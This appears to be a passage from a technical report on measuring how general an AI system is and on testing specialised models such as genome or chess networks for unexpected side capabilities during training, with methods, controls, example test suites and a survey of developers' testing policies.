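| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
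| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

These are all older models. Most have fairly balanced abilities, so the choice of mean makes little difference to them. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that the arithmetic mean, the simplest, may be good enough.

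The threshold matters much more than the choice of mean. The same eight of the 15 models count as general at 3.0 and 3.5, but only four of them do at 4.0, and only o1 does at 4.5. All three means give the same result at each of these thresholds.

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to regulators, but they say that 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as a general-purpose model, and they give GPT-4o as an example. In their own table, however, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three means, so it doesn't qualify on the published numbers. They don't explain the discrepancy. The result depends on a gap of 0.1, and the table gives no margins of error. GPT-4o might still qualify under a pass rule if enough of its separate scores reached 4.0, but the passage is about means.

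Pass rules can be just as sensitive. Burden and colleagues found that several models changed category when the required number of domains changed slightly. They suggest requiring three out of four domains as one possibility, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses.

Burden and colleagues would also like to recalibrate the scales so that one person in 10 can solve a question at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. This would make the numbers easier to interpret, but the top of the scale is hard to calibrate because a tester might need about 100,000 people to see one correct answer at level 5. They suggest estimating the higher levels from results at the middle ones. The scores in the table use the current scales. After recalibration, a score of 4 would mean solving half of the questions that only one person in 10,000 can solve, so regulators would have to choose a new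 threshold.

### A specialised system that becomes broader

The choice of mean matters a great deal for an unbalanced system. Imagine a theorem prover that scores 5 in quantitative and logical reasoning and 1 in each of the other three domains. At a later checkpoint, those three scores have all risen to 2. Compare this with a prover that has instead improved only in its own field:

| Checkpoint | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
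|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Later, if it became broader | 5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.75 | 2.51 | 2.35 |
| Later, if it only got better at reasoning | 8, 1, 1, 1 | 2.75 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

The arithmetic mean is 2.75 in both later cases, so a developer who tracked only that number couldn't tell whether the prover had become more general. The harmonic mean distinguishes the two cases, rising by 88% when the prover becomes broader but by only about 2% when it improves only at reasoning.

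A pass line at 4 would miss the change, because the prover passes in only one domain both before and after. It would still pass in only one if its other three scores rose to 3.9. A regulator may want this, because a prover with scores of 2 is not a general-purpose system, but it would not help a developer watching for early changes.

The harmonic mean has the opposite problem if one score is close to zero. Suppose the prover scores 5, 0.1, 1 and 1, and the last two scores then rise to 3. The harmonic mean rises only from 0.33 to 0.37, because the score of 0.1 outweighs the others. Many specialised systems will score near zero on some ability, perhaps because they have no way to express it.

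All of these numbers also miss changes within a domain. If a chess network learns to play draughts, both games probably count as quantitative and logical reasoning. The network has gained a side capability, but its reasoning score might hardly rise.

### Systems that cannot take instructions

Before any testing, Burden and colleagues exclude systems that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. This rules out many specialised systems, such as chess networks and weather models.

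This makes sense for a regulator looking for models that people can use for many purposes, but less sense for a developer who wants to know what a network has learned, because a system can have abilities that its users cannot request. Burden and colleagues similarly argue that some outputs are too limited to show much competence. A model that can only return a single bit could not demonstrate logical reasoning, except perhaps by answering multiple-choice questions.

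The boundary is also not entirely clear, because Burden and colleagues count worked examples as instructions. The DNA model Evo 2 used such examples to learn rules for changing strings of bits, so it might pass this step even though it cannot follow a written request. A developer can skip the exclusion and keep the rest of the method, but will then need tests that suit the system's unusual inputs.

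### Other ways to measure generality

José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on ADeLe and the JRC framework, had earlier proposed a measure that separates generality from overall ability. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), he and his colleagues start with p(h), the share of tasks at difficulty h that a system can solve. They then calculate:

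capability = ∫ p(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h p(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the success curve. The spread is small if the system solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it, and large if the system solves some very hard tasks but fails some very easy ones, as a specialised system does.

This measure works well for the theorem prover. Suppose each domain has the same number of tasks, and the prover solves every task up to its score in that domain and none beyond it. The spread is then the standard deviation of the four scores. Generality rises from 0.58 to 0.77 when the prover becomes broader, and falls to 0.33 when it improves only at reasoning.

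But generality can also rise because a system has got worse. If the prover's reasoning score dropped from 5 to 3 and nothing else changed, its generality would double to 1.15. A system that could solve all of the easiest tasks and nothing harder would have infinite generality. The developer therefore has to look at capability as well. The result also depends on how the tester defines difficulty. In the supplement to the journal version of the ADeLe work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that generality is only distinct from capability if the tester measures abilities against demands or difficulties, rather than just collecting benchmark percentages.

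#### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [task weight × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

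Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. A system scores highly if it learns tasks very different from those it has practised, with little prior knowledge and few examples. The full formula also averages over the different sequences of training examples the system might receive.

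Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because he defines its terms using the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and there is no general way to find that length. A tester can still measure something similar, such as how many examples a system needs to reach a certain score on an unfamiliar task. For instance, the largest version of Evo 2 needed a quarter as many examples as the smallest to beat a simple baseline. That comparison shows more about a general method of learning than a test of biology knowledge would.

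Testing how well a model learns from examples can't replace testing its existing abilities. A model that has memorised a great deal of chemistry may learn nothing new from examples and still be able to do far more than its developers intended.

#### Comparisons with people

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It scores them on ten abilities, including mathematics, memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores about 57.

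The limit of 10 points per ability stops a specialised system from looking general. A system that was better at mathematics than any person, but could do nothing else, would score at most 10 out of 100, however much its mathematics improved. But the scale is coarse, since a specialised system might gain several new abilities and raise its score by only a point or two.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing measures of this kind do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, learning and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. For each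 faculty, the system's score is the percentage of people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues keep the ten percentages separate, as a capability profile with one score for each faculty, instead of combining them into a single score. An AI system could, for example, be above the human median in nine faculties and far below it in the tenth. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, because the questions may be poor, the tasks may not isolate the intended faculty, and the system may answer differently each time.

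Percentiles are not very useful for detecting small abilities. If a chess network's success rate on simple logic puzzles rises from 2% to 9%, but almost every adult solves at least half of them, the network outperforms almost nobody at either checkpoint, so its percentile barely changes despite the improvement.

#### Weights taken from other models

Another report for the JRC chooses the weights statistically. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 language models on four benchmarks covering academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. To apply the resulting formula, a tester multiplies each benchmark result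 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

This combination accounts for 69% of the variation between the models. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally (23% to 26% each), so the combination is close to an ordinary average.

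Hobbhahn and colleagues intend the formula to identify models that are as capable as the most advanced ones, which is a separate category in the AI Act. They do not present it as a measure of generality, and it is not one. Gaining 34 percentage points in mathematics alone raises the score by about as much as gaining 10 points on each of the other three benchmarks, so a developer who used the formula to test for generality could mistake an improvement in mathematics for a broader range of abilities.

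The weights also depend on which models are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier studies of this kind. One found three underlying abilities in language models, and the other found only one. There is even less reason to expect weights taken from language models to suit a protein model.

One score in the trial was badly misleading. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the problem, but they knew the model's reputation. The developer of a new specialised system would have no reputation to check the score against.

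### Whether AI abilities fit a human scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single score for general intelligence can be correct. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, so a system is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. But the number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no uniquely correct way to list or weight them. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different one.

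For example, the theorem prover's score at the earlier checkpoint could be 2.00, 1.50 or 1.25, depending on which mean is used. A different choice of domains could change it further.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that AI systems are likely to have what they call strange intelligence, a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would be very unusual in a person. People who do well on IQ tests may also tend to be good at certain other things, but we can't assume the same of an AI system. Their example is image classifiers, which can recognise objects under a wide range of conditions but mislabel some images after changes too small for people to see. Some researchers take such mistakes as proof that the classifiers aren't really intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

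The tester has to check each ability separately. A specialised system may fail an easy question outside its field and still have broad abilities, or it may pass one impressive test and have no other abilities.

A capability profile avoids part of the objection because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much each ability should count. It also often allows a clear comparison between two checkpoints. If the theorem prover goes from 5, 1, 1, 1 to 5, 2, 2, 2, every weighted average rises as long as the last three domains have some weight. People can disagree about how general the prover is and still agree that it has gained abilities outside its field.

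This doesn't always work. If the scores change to 4, 2, 1, 1, the prover has become better at one thing and worse at another. Whether its average rises or falls then depends on the weights, so the developer should report both changes.

A tester who uses a profile must still choose which abilities to include. Most of the lists in these frameworks come from research on human psychology, and Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems probably have some cognitive processes that people lack. A test based on a human list would miss any ability that only AI systems have. ADeLe's success at predicting results suggests that human categories work reasonably well for language models, but those models learned from text written by people. The objection to human lists is much stronger for a network trained only on genomes or weather maps.

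A developer of such a network should probably use a more detailed profile than the JRC's four domains, with separate scores for tasks close to the target domain and tasks far from it. If they also want a single number to track during training, the average of all scores outside the target domain is a good choice. For the theorem prover, this average rises from 1 to 2 when the system becomes broader, but stays at 1 if the system only gets better at proving theorems.

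## Building tests that fit a specialised system

Most tests of general ability consist of written questions. A protein model takes in strings of amino acids and a chess network takes in board positions, so a low score on such a test would only show that the system can't read the questions.

The developer has to build tests in the system's own format. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that keep learning. They argue that looking for one standard set of tests is futile, and that testers need a theory of how to construct tests for a given system and purpose.

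The developer of a specialised system should write down its target domain, list what its inputs and outputs can express, and then build tests at increasing distance from that domain. A language model narrowed to one use, such as the hospital's summariser, can still read ordinary questions, so its tester can skip most of the work of translating tests into a form the system accepts, but the tests still need controls.

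### Describing the domain and the format

A job description like "chess" is too vague to test against. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, suggest breaking a model's job into the specific behaviours people expect. For a program that detects pedestrians, these might include recognising wheelchair users and coping with extreme weather. The tester can create test items for each behaviour by selecting relevant photographs from existing data, altering photographs (for instance by adding rain), filling in templates, or collecting new examples.

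A developer looking for side capabilities has to extend the list of test tasks beyond the system's domain and mark each task as inside, outside or borderline. Doing this before testing prevents anyone from deciding after a surprising result that the task was part of the system's job all along.

The next step is to work out how much the system can express. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a network that returns one move gives about as much information as five yes-or-no answers. A genome model that writes 1,000 letters, each with four possibilities, gives as much information as 2,000 yes-or-no answers. Many networks also calculate a probability for every possible output, even if users never see it, and a tester can use these probabilities to set multiple-choice questions. For example, a tester can have a protein model choose between two sequences by checking which one it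 gives the higher probability.

The tester also needs a way to specify the task. A chess network can only be asked for a good chess move, so the tester can either retrain it on a new task or build positions in which the best move also solves a puzzle. A genome model is more flexible because it continues whatever sequence it receives, so a few examples in its input can specify the task.

### Tests inside the domain and next to it

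The tests closest to a system's specialty use unfamiliar tasks within its domain, such as the chess positions with 15 white knights. In those positions, a network usually found legal moves but rarely good ones. Passing such a test means the system has learned something that works beyond its training examples, but it doesn't count as a side capability.

These tests are still useful when looking for generality. If a system fails at unfamiliar versions of its own job but passes a test in a remote field, the remote test is probably faulty. Tests of specific skills can also help predict how well a model handles new material. Yang and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that judges whether a product review is positive. All were about equally accurate on reviews of home and kitchen goods. They then measured eight skills, such as handling negation, and used the scores to predict each version's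 accuracy on ten other kinds of product. The skill scores significantly improved the predictions for five of the ten, and they helped more when the new reviews were less like the training data. But the task was always to judge reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that such scores predict success at a different kind of task.

Neighbouring tasks are outside the target domain but in the same field. A tester might try a chess network on draughts, or a model of bacterial DNA on human DNA. A pass means the system has become broader within its field. This may be unsurprising, since bacteria and people, for example, use almost the same genetic code. The developer should therefore estimate beforehand how much of the skill will carry over, and investigate if the score is much higher than expected.

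### Remote tasks in the system's own format

Remote tasks come from other fields, so the tester has to re-encode them in symbols that the system accepts. For a chess network, the tester could build positions in which the white king must get through a maze of blocked pawns to make a winning capture. A network that reliably finds the route can solve at least some mazes. The mazes should be much longer and stranger than anything in real games, because a sceptic could otherwise reply that finding a route for the king is just chess.

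A counting test for a genome model is easy to write in DNA letters. The sequence ACAACAAAC contains one A, then two, then three, each group followed by a C. A model that can count upwards should continue with AAAAC. If it can do this from many starting points and with different letters, it has an ability that has little to do with biology.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the encoding may be the problem. Breslow and colleagues decided against translating ordinary reasoning questions into DNA because the genome model would have received an unnatural version of each question. Even their much simpler tasks may have clashed with what Evo 2 had learned about biology. In one task, the model had to copy the last bit of a string to every position, then shift the string one place to the right. The largest Qwen3 language model they tested got this right every time, but the largest Evo 2 got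 it right only half the time. Breslow and colleagues suggest that shifts are hard for Evo 2 because they are very rare in DNA, where moving a sequence by one letter can ruin a whole protein.

The tester should try several encodings of each task and report all the scores. If the system passes with only one encoding, it may be using a shortcut in that encoding, so the tester should retest it with new items. If the system fails with every encoding, the ability is probably absent or very weak, although the tester may have missed an encoding that would have worked.

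### New rules from examples in the input

Tests of in-context learning check for a general method, because the system has to work out a rule it has never practised. The experiment on Evo 2 is a good example to follow. Breslow and colleagues started with 30 simple operations on strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or checking which bit is more common. They had an AI coding model, GPT-5-Codex, combine these into 100 short programs, and checked that no two programs always gave the same output. Each program generates the correct answers, so nobody has to mark items by hand. Picking new letters for each trial prevents Evo 2 from relying on a fixed code.

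They also graded the rules by how many of the eight input bits affect the output. A rule that always gives the same output is grade 0, and one that flips every bit is grade 8. With 128 examples, the largest Evo 2 model was almost perfect at grade 0 and scored about 20% at grade 8.

But a system can get many of these items right without working out the rule. When the examples include half of all possible strings, a new string almost always differs from one of them by only one bit. A simple program could find that example and copy its output. If the rule depends on two bits, the differing bit won't matter three times out of four, so the program will be right at least 75% of the time. On rules that depend on four bits, it will be right at least half the time. Evo 2 scored above 40% on rules of this medium complexity, which may be no better than the program's score.

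The best way to rule out copying is to use only one-to-one rules, such as flipping every bit, where no two inputs share an output. Longer strings also help, because 128 examples cover only 3% of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings.

Another option is to measure copying directly. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracks how strongly a language model favours the copied answer and the correct answer at every checkpoint. A tester could do the same with any model that outputs probabilities.

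### How quickly a system learns something new

Some systems can't learn from examples in the input because they only accept one position or one weather map at a time. The tester can instead fine-tune a copy of the network on a new task and record how many examples the copy needs. Bieger and colleagues argue that the most important measures of learning, like this one, relate a set level of performance to the time and knowledge needed to reach it.

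Suppose the new task is to tell whether a chessboard has an odd number of white pawns. The tester replaces the last layer of the chess network so that it answers yes or no, then trains separate copies on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labelled boards. The tester then tests every copy on the same new boards. If the chess network reaches 90% accuracy with 300 labelled boards and an untrained network needs 3,000, training on chess has cut the number of labelled boards needed to learn this task by a factor of ten.

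A pass means that something inside the network is reusable. It does not mean that the network could do the task before fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that a model already has but doesn't show, which is a separate use of the same technique.)

Quick learning on one task is weak evidence of generality, because the task may overlap with the system's specialty. Counting pawns, for example, may be useful in chess. The tester needs a range of tasks, including some with no plausible connection to the target domain. A network that learns all of them unusually quickly is more worrying than one that learns a single task very quickly.

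### Screening for hazardous abilities

To build a test for hazardous abilities, specialists first list the abilities that the system might plausibly have and that could help someone cause serious harm. The list should include abilities inside the target domain, because a system can become dangerous by getting better at its intended job, as with the biological risks of ESM3.

Testers should avoid asking the system to produce anything dangerous. They can usually find a harmless task that requires a similar skill instead, such as predicting how mutations affect a harmless protein. If the developer left material out of the training data for safety reasons, specialists can also check whether the system does better than chance on that material.

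The natural comparison is with tools that are already public, because a system that does no better than these adds less risk than one that clearly beats them. Passing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task doesn't prove that the system has the dangerous ability, but it is enough reason for specialists to investigate under tighter security. The test items and their results should stay confidential, because a detailed list of what a system can do would help someone misuse it.

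### A dispute that shows why controls matter

A high score on a remote task can have several causes, and only some involve a general ability. A dispute about GPT-2 shows how easily researchers can misread such a score.

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network trained only on text could be useful for other kinds of data. They kept almost all of GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only the small parts that take in the data, rescale it and give the answer. In one typical task, these parts made up less than 0.1% of the network. The tasks included evaluating nested lists of operations such as "maximum" and "minimum" (ListOps), recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10).

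The frozen network did about as well as networks trained entirely on the new tasks. For example, it got 98.0% of the digits right, compared with 99.1% for a network trained entirely on that task. Lu and colleagues suggested that training on language had taught it ways of processing information that work for any kind of data.

The paper's controls made the scores look less impressive. With random numbers in place of GPT-2's frozen weights, the network still recognised 91.7% of the digits, and it matched GPT-2's score of 100% on a task that involved combining two strings of bits. Another control used random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. It scored 97.2% on the digits, so most of GPT-2's advantage there came from having weights of a suitable size. Weight size doesn't explain GPT-2's advantage on the photographs, where these weights scored 56.5%, ordinary random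 weights 61.7% and GPT-2's real weights 68.2%.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, then repeated four of the tasks. The learning rate determines how much a network's weights change at each step of training. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for almost every task, and it was close to the point at which fully trained networks start to do badly. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates and chose the best one for each network. This is the percentage that each network got right:

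| Network | ListOps | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2's weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2's weights, all trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With proper tuning, frozen GPT-2 did worse on all four tasks than a network trained from scratch, so the original claim was wrong. But it beat the frozen random network on all four, which supports the narrower claim that training on text had produced something reusable. This advantage also depends on tuning. On digits, it shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 0.5, mostly because the random network did much better.

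Rothermel and colleagues also found a fault in the ListOps items. The software left out the closing brackets and cut off every sequence after 512 symbols, although some ran to 2,000, so the long ones were impossible to solve. A tester who re-encodes tasks can easily make the same kind of mistake. They can catch it by writing a short program that gets exactly the same input as the network and checking that it can work out the answers.

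### Four controls

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design shows how much of its score comes from training rather than from the network's structure. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven models trained on measurements over time with untrained copies. Each network was frozen, and a simple classifier was trained on its output. The trained networks averaged 68.9% and the untrained ones 66.4%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the seven trained models had a statistically significant advantage.

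The effect of initial training varies from one design to another. According to *DNA Language Models* (2026), a genome model called DNABERT-2 scored an average of 66.88 with its initial training and 45.97 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites work by Vishniakov and colleagues in which untrained genome networks sometimes matched or beat trained ones. The tester should run several untrained copies with different random weights, and tune each network separately, to avoid repeating the mistake in the GPT-2 experiment.

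A smaller model trained on the same data helps show whether a result depends on scale. Suppose a large genome model passes a counting test. If a model a hundredth of its size does just as well, the test probably detects a simple pattern in the data, and the result is not evidence that the large model has developed something new. The training data must be the same because it can matter more than size. *GENEB* (2026) reports that a model with 86 million weights, trained on human DNA, clearly outperformed one with 7 billion weights trained on the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms. The published versions of Evo 2 also differ in both training data and size, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size.

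If a simple method passes a test, a large model's pass is not evidence of general ability, so it is worth trying several simple methods on the same test. A lookup method, such as copying the answer to the most similar example, keeps the tester from mistaking copying for reasoning. On the time-series tasks, ROCKET, which applies thousands of random filters to the data, averaged 75.4%, while the best of the seven trained models averaged 73.1%. In genomics, *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) reports that a network with 4.5 million weights and no initial training matched DNABERT-2, which has 117 million.

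Private test items prevent the tester from mistaking memory for ability. When Breslow and colleagues wrote their bit-string tasks with ordinary 0s and 1s, Qwen3's scores rose enormously because the model had seen much similar material in training. A network trained only on DNA may have seen a nearly identical gene from a related species. The tester should remove items that closely resemble anything in the training data. For artificial tasks, a program can generate new items each time.

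### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

All of these tests look for abilities that someone thought to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one language model, which they call the scientist, to look for unexpected abilities and failures in another, the subject. The process is a loop:

1. The scientist receives a random selection of the tasks found so far.
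2. It invents a new type of task and writes a program that sets the questions and scores the answers. If the answers are open-ended, a language model judges them.
3. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records an ability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if it consistently fails.

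GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks, including logic puzzles, legal questions and code, at about $0.10 each. It solved a new puzzle with 17 clues, but couldn't carry out three simple changes to a sentence in order. About 20% of its proposals were still new when the search ended.

People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. But the scoring was slightly too generous, and people agreed with it less on very difficult tasks. This is a serious limitation for a developer looking for surprising abilities, because the most surprising successes are likely to be on difficult tasks.

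The choice of scientist also affects which tasks are produced. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the previous scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Lu, Hu and Clune recommend using several scientists.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a system that reduces the testing needed to evaluate a model on many abilities. ACE had a language model divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities, with 8,529 problems in total. It places the abilities on a map according to how similar their descriptions are. After testing a few, it estimates the scores for the rest from their neighbours on the map, then tests the ability that would be most informative, for instance the one with the least certain estimate. However,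 ACE can only choose from abilities that the language model has already listed.

Both systems were built for subjects that understand text. Adapting the search to a genome model looks feasible, since the scientist can still be a language model that writes each task as a program. Ordinary software would then convert the items into DNA letters and check the answers. Breslow and colleagues already used a language model to write their 100 rules, although they didn't run a continuing search. The scientist would need to start with very easy tasks and adjust the difficulty in small steps, because a specialised system will fail most tasks.

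ACE's map would be harder to adapt. It relies on the assumption that abilities with similar descriptions have similar scores, which is plausible for language models but may not be true of a network that has never seen language. Grouping tasks by how several test networks perform on them would be safer. For a chess network that returns only one move, the scientist would have to invent positions or fine-tuning tasks, which would make the search slower and more limited.

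A large search will also produce false alarms. If a system with no real ability has a 1% chance of passing each task, it will pass about 13 of 1,330 tasks by luck. The tester should repeat every apparent success with new items and the usual controls. A language model tends to propose tasks that people would think of, so this kind of search may miss abilities specific to a network trained on genomes.

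### An example: tests for a genome model

Imagine that a company has trained a model with 2 billion weights to predict the next letter in bacterial genomes. Its target domain is writing bacterial DNA and judging which mutations would damage a bacterial gene. It accepts up to 8,000 letters, and returns a continuation and the probability of each letter. The company could use the following suite, in which the numbers are illustrative:

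| Test | Controls | Items | Result that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain:** choose the real gene over an altered copy, in bacterial families left out of training | Small model trained on the same data; closest match in the training data | 1,000 | None from a high score. A low score casts doubt on passes elsewhere |
| **Neighbouring:** the same choice for plant and animal genes | Untrained network; a program that counts short letter patterns | 1,000 | More than 5 percentage points above the best control, and above the company's forecast |
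| **Remote:** continue counting sequences, sort letters and close nested brackets, all written as DNA | Untrained network; small model; a program that repeats the latest pattern | 600 (200 per task) | More than 10 points above the best control on any task |
| **New rules:** learn one-to-one rules for 12-bit strings from 32 examples | Small model; a program that copies the most similar example | 800 (100 rules, 8 trials each) | At least 16 right answers, spread over four or more rules |
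| **Learning speed:** fine-tune on six tasks unrelated to biology, with 30 to 3,000 training examples | Untrained network; random weights with the same average and spread in each layer | 3,000 (500 per task) | Needs less than a third as many examples as either control on two or more tasks |
| **Hazards:** harmless stand-ins for abilities chosen by specialists | Best public tools | 200 | Any clear advantage over the public tools |
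| **Open search:** tasks invented by two different language models | Untrained network; simple lookup program | 500 tasks with 20 items each, then 200 new items for each apparent pass | Any task that the model passes twice and the controls fail |

The number of items determines how small a change the company can detect. In a test with two choices and 1,000 items, luck can easily create a gap of four percentage points between equally good models, so a gap of five is about the smallest worth investigating. The test of new rules needs far fewer right answers because a random guess at a 12-bit string is right once in 4,096 tries, and guessing would produce no right answers in most sets of 800. The right answers have to come from several rules because a model might already know one of them from biology.

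A test for a genome model could easily include a rule the model might already have learned from DNA. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so the two strands of a DNA molecule carry matching sequences that run in opposite directions. If A stands for 0 and T for 1, flipping every bit and reversing the string turns one strand into the other, which a genome model might learn to do in training. The company should represent the bits with a pair such as A and C. It should also leave out the rule that copies the input unchanged, because genomes contain many repeated sequences.

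The combination of results also matters. If the model passes only the neighbouring test, it has probably learned biology that applies beyond bacteria. If it passes the test of new rules but fails every remote task, it may have a general way of learning but few ready-made abilities outside biology. If it learns unrelated tasks quickly but fails everything else outside its domain, users can't yet do anything new with it, though someone who fine-tuned it might.

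## Testing during training

A developer has to choose which checkpoints to test, because running the test suite on every one would usually cost too much and would produce many false alarms.

### Choosing checkpoints

The most useful way to schedule tests is by the amount of computation used in training, because the network changes only when training changes its weights. A developer can space the tests evenly, such as every 2% of the run, or by a constant ratio, such as each time the total computation has grown by 25%. A constant ratio puts more of the tests early in the run.

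The parity experiments by Nam and colleagues give a reason to prefer a constant ratio. They derived a formula for how strongly a network has learned one of its tasks after training for a time T:

strength = 1 / (1 + (1/s − 1) e^(−cfT))

Here s is the strength at the start, as a fraction of full strength, f is the task's share of the training data, and c is a constant that covers factors such as the learning rate. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, and a task half as common takes twice as long to reach half strength. In the main experiment, the formula predicts that the second most common task takes about 3 times as long as the first to reach half strength, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The researchers set c using a network that learned a single task, and the formula then predicted fairly well when a network with five tasks would learn each one.

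The formula also implies that rarer tasks take longer to climb from 10% to 90% of full strength. But if every task starts at a thousandth of full strength, the total training time grows by a factor of about 1.9 during the climb, however rare the task is. A developer who tests each time the total training time doubles would catch each climb about once, and testing at every 25% increase would catch it about three times. The networks were small and learned unrelated tasks from a fixed mixture of data, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a real run.

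Spacing tests by a constant ratio of compute leaves long gaps near the end of training. In a 90-day run with steady computing power, the last 25% increase in total compute takes 18 days. The developer can also set a maximum time between tests, such as one week. Time still matters after training ends, because people find better ways to get abilities out of the same weights.

Any change to the training data or method calls for extra tests. Suppose the company with the bacterial genome model adds human DNA halfway through, or switches from predicting letters to reinforcement learning. It should test the last checkpoint before the change and one soon after. If a score jumps, the company can resume training from the earlier checkpoint without the change and see whether the jump still happens.

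It also helps to save many more checkpoints than anyone plans to test. A model with 2 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand copies fit on a few ordinary hard drives. If a score jumps between two tests, the tester can test the checkpoint halfway between them, then repeat this on the half that contains the jump. Four extra tests can narrow the location of a single lasting jump to one-sixteenth of the original interval.

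### What the large developers have committed to

The companies that build the largest general models publish policies on testing for dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that developers typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

Early policies set numerical intervals between tests. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* records that OpenAI's first draft called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. (Effective compute is computation adjusted for improvements in training methods.) An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months. Another forum post, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, favours the shorter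 interval on the grounds that in-context learning fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important ability might appear within a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests.

Current policies rely more on events and stages of development. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, the company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After a round of post-training (the training that follows the initial text prediction), it checks various later checkpoints for a meaningful change in capability. Google may test more often if progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer, which is the gap between the score that triggers an alert and the dangerous level. The framework's account of this process gives no fixed interval in compute or days.

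The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires Risk Reports on the safety of the company's models at the time of publication. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

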